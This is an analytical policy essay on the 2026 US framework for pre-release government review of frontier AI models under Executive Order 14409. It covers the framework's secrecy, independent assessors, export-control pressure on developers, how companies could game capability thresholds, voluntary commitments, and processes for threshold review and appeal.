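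Under Executive Order 14409, government officials decide which models are covered. They have intelligence about attackers and can compare models from several companies, but they see an unreleased model only if its developer offers it. A wide scope gives agencies early access to more hacking tools, which helps the NSA because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. A narrow scope saves staff time and avoids accusations of overreach. When Trump signed the order, the White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to PBS.

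Officials' errors are the hardest to find because the tests and the threshold are classified. If officials cover a model by mistake, its developer can complain but may not know which test result to dispute. Developers have no reason to complain when officials mistakenly clear a dangerous model.

An outside assessor, such as an auditing firm or a nonprofit, can apply the same methods to many companies and publish those methods for others to check. But it sees only what each developer shows it, and if the developer also pays, the assessor may be lenient to keep the client. An assessor paid for each assessment also has a reason to want the commitments to cover more models.

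The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes two kinds of assessment. Confirmatory assessments check how a developer ran its own tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions, while robustness assessments use independent methods. A confirmatory assessment should catch a company that misreports its scores, but a company whose tests are too weak to reveal a dangerous skill might still pass. A second, independent set of tests would be more likely to expose that problem.

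The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory federal testing that would rely on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from scratch. The institute suggests that the government could do the testing faster and more independently while there are only about five frontier developers. That argument weakens as the scope widens, because models behind the frontier come from many more companies.

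### The framework nobody outside can read

On 3 August 2026, a White House official said that the framework under Executive Order 14409 had been finished by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already given feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day, officials went over it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

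The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold but not the framework, which is supposed to contain the rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property during a review. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework publicly "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

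The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that late disclosure would be nearly useless because new models were already going through the review and California's legislators were about to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal ones.

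The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October and its list of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. One record is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework. Almost all of the other 28 are emails that told AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

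The earliest of those emails is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were choosing who got early access before they had a final text to apply.

The government gave national security as one ground for withholding the framework. That exemption applies only to properly classified information, so the claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August unless somebody classified the document later. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November.

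The public may also learn less about test results. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either.

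### What secrecy protects

A published cyber test can quickly stop measuring what its designers intended. Developers can train on its tasks, deliberately or because the tasks turn up in text collected from the internet. Public benchmarks seem to have this problem already, since they make open models look closer to the frontier than private benchmarks do. A published test would also show foreign governments which attacks American officials fear most.

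Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in a collection of reactions published by the institute, lists the classified benchmarks among the order's important steps towards managing security risks more systematically. Critics of the framework, in a coalition letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, concede that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it, but ask for its standards, requirements and structure to be disclosed.

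The main objection is that companies outside the meetings can't tell whether the framework covers them. Without knowing this, a developer can't plan a launch or decide how much security a training run needs. Fortune reported that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. The three companies that commented on the draft were able to read the rules and had a chance to shape them.

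Secrecy could also hide favouritism. If officials covered one company's model but spared a rival's equally capable one, nobody outside could show it. This may be why groups with such different politics object. According to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026), the letter has more than two dozen signatories, including the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. The signatories also say that Congress needs to see the framework while it considers its own rules.

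The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because "the framework" and its tests contain several kinds of information:

| Information | Harm from publishing it | Value to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | High: developers can train on them and attackers can study them | Low for most companies |
| Exact cut-off score | Moderate: developers can aim just below it | High for developers near the line |
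| Types of skill that lead to coverage | Low if the description is general | High |
| Names of trusted partners | Moderate: it reveals customers and possible targets | Moderate: it would expose favouritism |
| Deadlines, confidentiality rules and appeals | Very low | High |

Export controls offer a precedent for publishing some of this and classifying the rest. De Mooy points out that the encryption rules published key lengths, so companies could work out their obligations, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. An AI scheme could similarly announce that it covers models that can break into a defended company network without human help, but keep its test networks secret. Developers would still be unsure about borderline models, but most would know whether to expect a review.

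The case for keeping the test tasks secret is therefore strong, and the case for keeping the cut-off secret is arguable. Publishing the deadlines seems very unlikely to help an attacker.

### Separating the standard from the verdict

Outside checks are possible even if the tests stay secret. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA director helps both to set the standard for covered models and to decide which models meet it. With no outside experts involved, nobody can catch a technical mistake.

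Its proposal would bring in federally funded research and development centres, which do research for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Defense Department would designate qualified centres as third-party assessors, but cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way through its FedRAMP programme.

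These centres have secure buildings, and their staff already work with the agencies responsible for the benchmarks. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would test. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does.

The Federation admits that another assessor would take time and money, but thinks both are manageable because the contracts and facilities exist. The assessment would come before the 30 days of government access begin, so it could delay a launch even if officials kept to their limit. Starting the assessment while the model is in training would avoid some of that delay, but the version tested might be much weaker than the final one.

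More seriously, the centres are independent of AI companies but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. A centre should be willing to report a technical fault such as a badly configured test, but it may be less willing to report that its sponsor has set the threshold in the wrong place.

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, has proposed an independent body, supported by industry and overseen by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits, according to 高. This idea has the opposite weakness, because an assessor with industry funding would be freer to disagree with the NSA but less free to disagree with Google. For a classified cyber threshold, the Federation's version is probably better, because the assessors need clearances and the most worrying conflict of interest is commercial.

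### How voluntary the US scheme is

Executive Order 14409 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used a different power to take two models off the market.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. Protect Democracy states that the bureau had never before used export controls to restrict access to a model. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the bureau lifted the controls completely on 30 June. Protect Democracy is a party to a lawsuit, but Forlini also reports that the controls effectively took the models off the market. Forlini adds that the government worked with Anthropic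 to strengthen security before the models returned.

OpenAI's case involved no public order. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, and officials approved each partner individually, according to 高. The general release followed on 9 July.

Both episodes came before the framework was finished, so they don't show how officials behave under it, but every company at the August meeting knew about them. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the result as "soft compliance", in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes heavy regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime" in comments quoted by Fortune.

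De Mooy takes a narrower view of the government's formal powers, in which an executive order can't create a new licensing system by itself and officials need an existing law to compel a developer. The June directive shows that they are willing to look for one. Joining is therefore formally voluntary, but a company that stays out still risks an export-control order, and the government has published no threshold for which models such an order would cover.

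Such pressure lets drafters set a wider scope without losing American developers. But the developers' cooperation then depends on what they expect officials to do to them, and those expectations can change with a new administration or another incident.

### Staying just under the line

A company can avoid coverage without lying by running a test several times and submitting the most convenient result. Suppose the cut-off is 60, a model's true score is 62, and results have a standard deviation of three points. A single run has about a 25% chance of scoring below 60, but five independent runs have about a 77% chance of producing at least one score below 60. A scheme can prevent this by requiring companies to report every run and basing the decision on the average score.

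A company that gets its model below a capability threshold by removing a dangerous skill has done what the threshold is meant to encourage. But a company can also stop training just short of a compute limit and make up the difference with better methods, which avoids coverage without making the model safer. This kind of gaming does more harm when the threshold is a weaker proxy for risk.

Keeping the cut-off secret makes it harder for developers to aim just below it, but mainly for newcomers. A large developer that asks about several models learns more about the cut-off from each answer. If officials say that a model scoring 70 on the developer's own tests is covered and one scoring 60 is not, the cut-off is probably between those scores.

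Splitting a dangerous ability among several models is harder to stop. One model could find software flaws and another could turn them into attacks, with each model below the cut-off and ordinary software passing work between them. De Mooy would therefore extend coverage from single models to systems of AI agents, and hold whoever assembles a system accountable for it. A voluntary commitment can partly do this if each company tests the most capable combination of models that it sells or uses itself, but it can't cover every combination that customers put together.

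Renaming a model helps only where coverage depends on the name, and a rule that follows the base model removes most of the benefit.

A company can also choose when to submit a model. According to Fortune, officials were open to earlier versions in July but in August asked companies for models as close to launch as possible. The later timing makes officials less likely to clear a weak early checkpoint, but the developer's staff may use a dangerous model for months before the government sees it.

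The framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days. Fortune takes this to mean the developer's own staff, though it might mean the government's. If Fortune is right, a company that relies on its newest model for research could lose access to it for a month, and would then have a strong reason to submit it late or not at all.

### Promises without an enforcer

A company can also sign a commitment and do very little to carry it out. The September 2026 Joint Commitment relies on an internal team, an auditor and a board committee, all of which the company appoints. If the auditor finds a failure and the board ignores it, no outside body is responsible for stepping in. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it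 leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that publicly breaks its commitment might face a case. But the commission would have to show that the commitment covered the model involved. Because the commitment does not define "frontier model", the company could easily argue that it did not.

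The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises comes from the 2023 White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scores the public disclosures of 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The companies are the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024.

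OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the study could score only public evidence and companies have good reasons to keep security details private. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

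To an outsider, a zero could mean that the company broke its promise or kept it quietly. If the promise's scope is vague, a zero could also mean that the company had no covered model and so nothing to protect. A public list of covered models would rule out this last explanation, and a short auditor's statement could help distinguish the other two without revealing how the security works.

Leaving a scheme should be at least as visible as failing to comply. Signatories could promise six months' notice before they withdraw, and agree that duties for models already covered continue until those duties would normally end. Nobody could force a company to honour these promises, but customers and governments would know when it stopped doing so. A benefit that only members receive would also give companies a reason to stay. De Mooy suggests that the US government could let companies advertise that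 a model has completed its review.

### Changing the threshold

Thresholds need regular review because models keep improving. At METR's latest rate of progress, time horizons grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year, so a capability threshold reviewed yearly could be badly out of date well before its next review.

Some events should therefore prompt an earlier review:

- A model scores far ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did.
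- The best models get close to the highest achievable score on a test used for coverage.
- A model below the line causes or assists a serious incident.
- Defenders fix most of the weaknesses that a dangerous skill depends on, in which case the threshold may be too low.

A review changes little if nobody has the power to act on it. California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. Under Executive Order 14409, officials must "develop and maintain" the classified tests, so they can presumably update the tests, but outsiders can't see when they do.

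In a voluntary scheme, requiring every signatory's consent to change the threshold would give each one a veto. The signatories could instead borrow the EU's method. A technical panel would propose a new threshold and publish its reasons, and the change would take effect after 60 days unless most signatories objected. A company that disagreed could leave the scheme, but it could not block the change on its own.

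Lowering a threshold to cover more models should be quicker than raising it. If a new attack method makes weaker models dangerous, the panel could lower the threshold at once for 90 days and then confirm or drop the change. If the panel was mistaken, developers would run some unnecessary tests. Raising the threshold exempts models that were covered, and nobody can reverse the consequences for open-weight models, so the panel should wait for new test results before raising it. When a lower threshold newly covers a model already in training, its developer should take on only the duties it can still carry out.

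Developers also need a way to challenge decisions about particular models. De Mooy would give them a written explanation, with narrow redactions for national security, and let them appeal to a different government authority. She would also set a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

Release by default protects developers from endless delay, but finishing reviews on time then depends on the agency having enough staff. A proposal examined by the Institute for Security and Technology has a similar deadline, and the institute warns that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with new releases. If five companies submit models in the same month and evaluators can handle three, two models go out without a finished review. A scheme could allow one short extension when evaluators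 are overloaded and require the agency to publish how often it uses the extension.

A three-month appeal is no use when the review lasts only 30 days. If the tests are classified, a research centre that did not take part in the original assessment could retest the model and report within about ten days.

A developer will appeal a decision to cover its model but not a decision to leave it out, so appeals correct only wrongful inclusions. Other agencies, independent evaluators and rival companies should therefore be able to request that a model be covered, as the EU's scientific panel can by alerting the Commission. Rivals will sometimes make requests just to cause trouble, so the scheme should require test results with each one.
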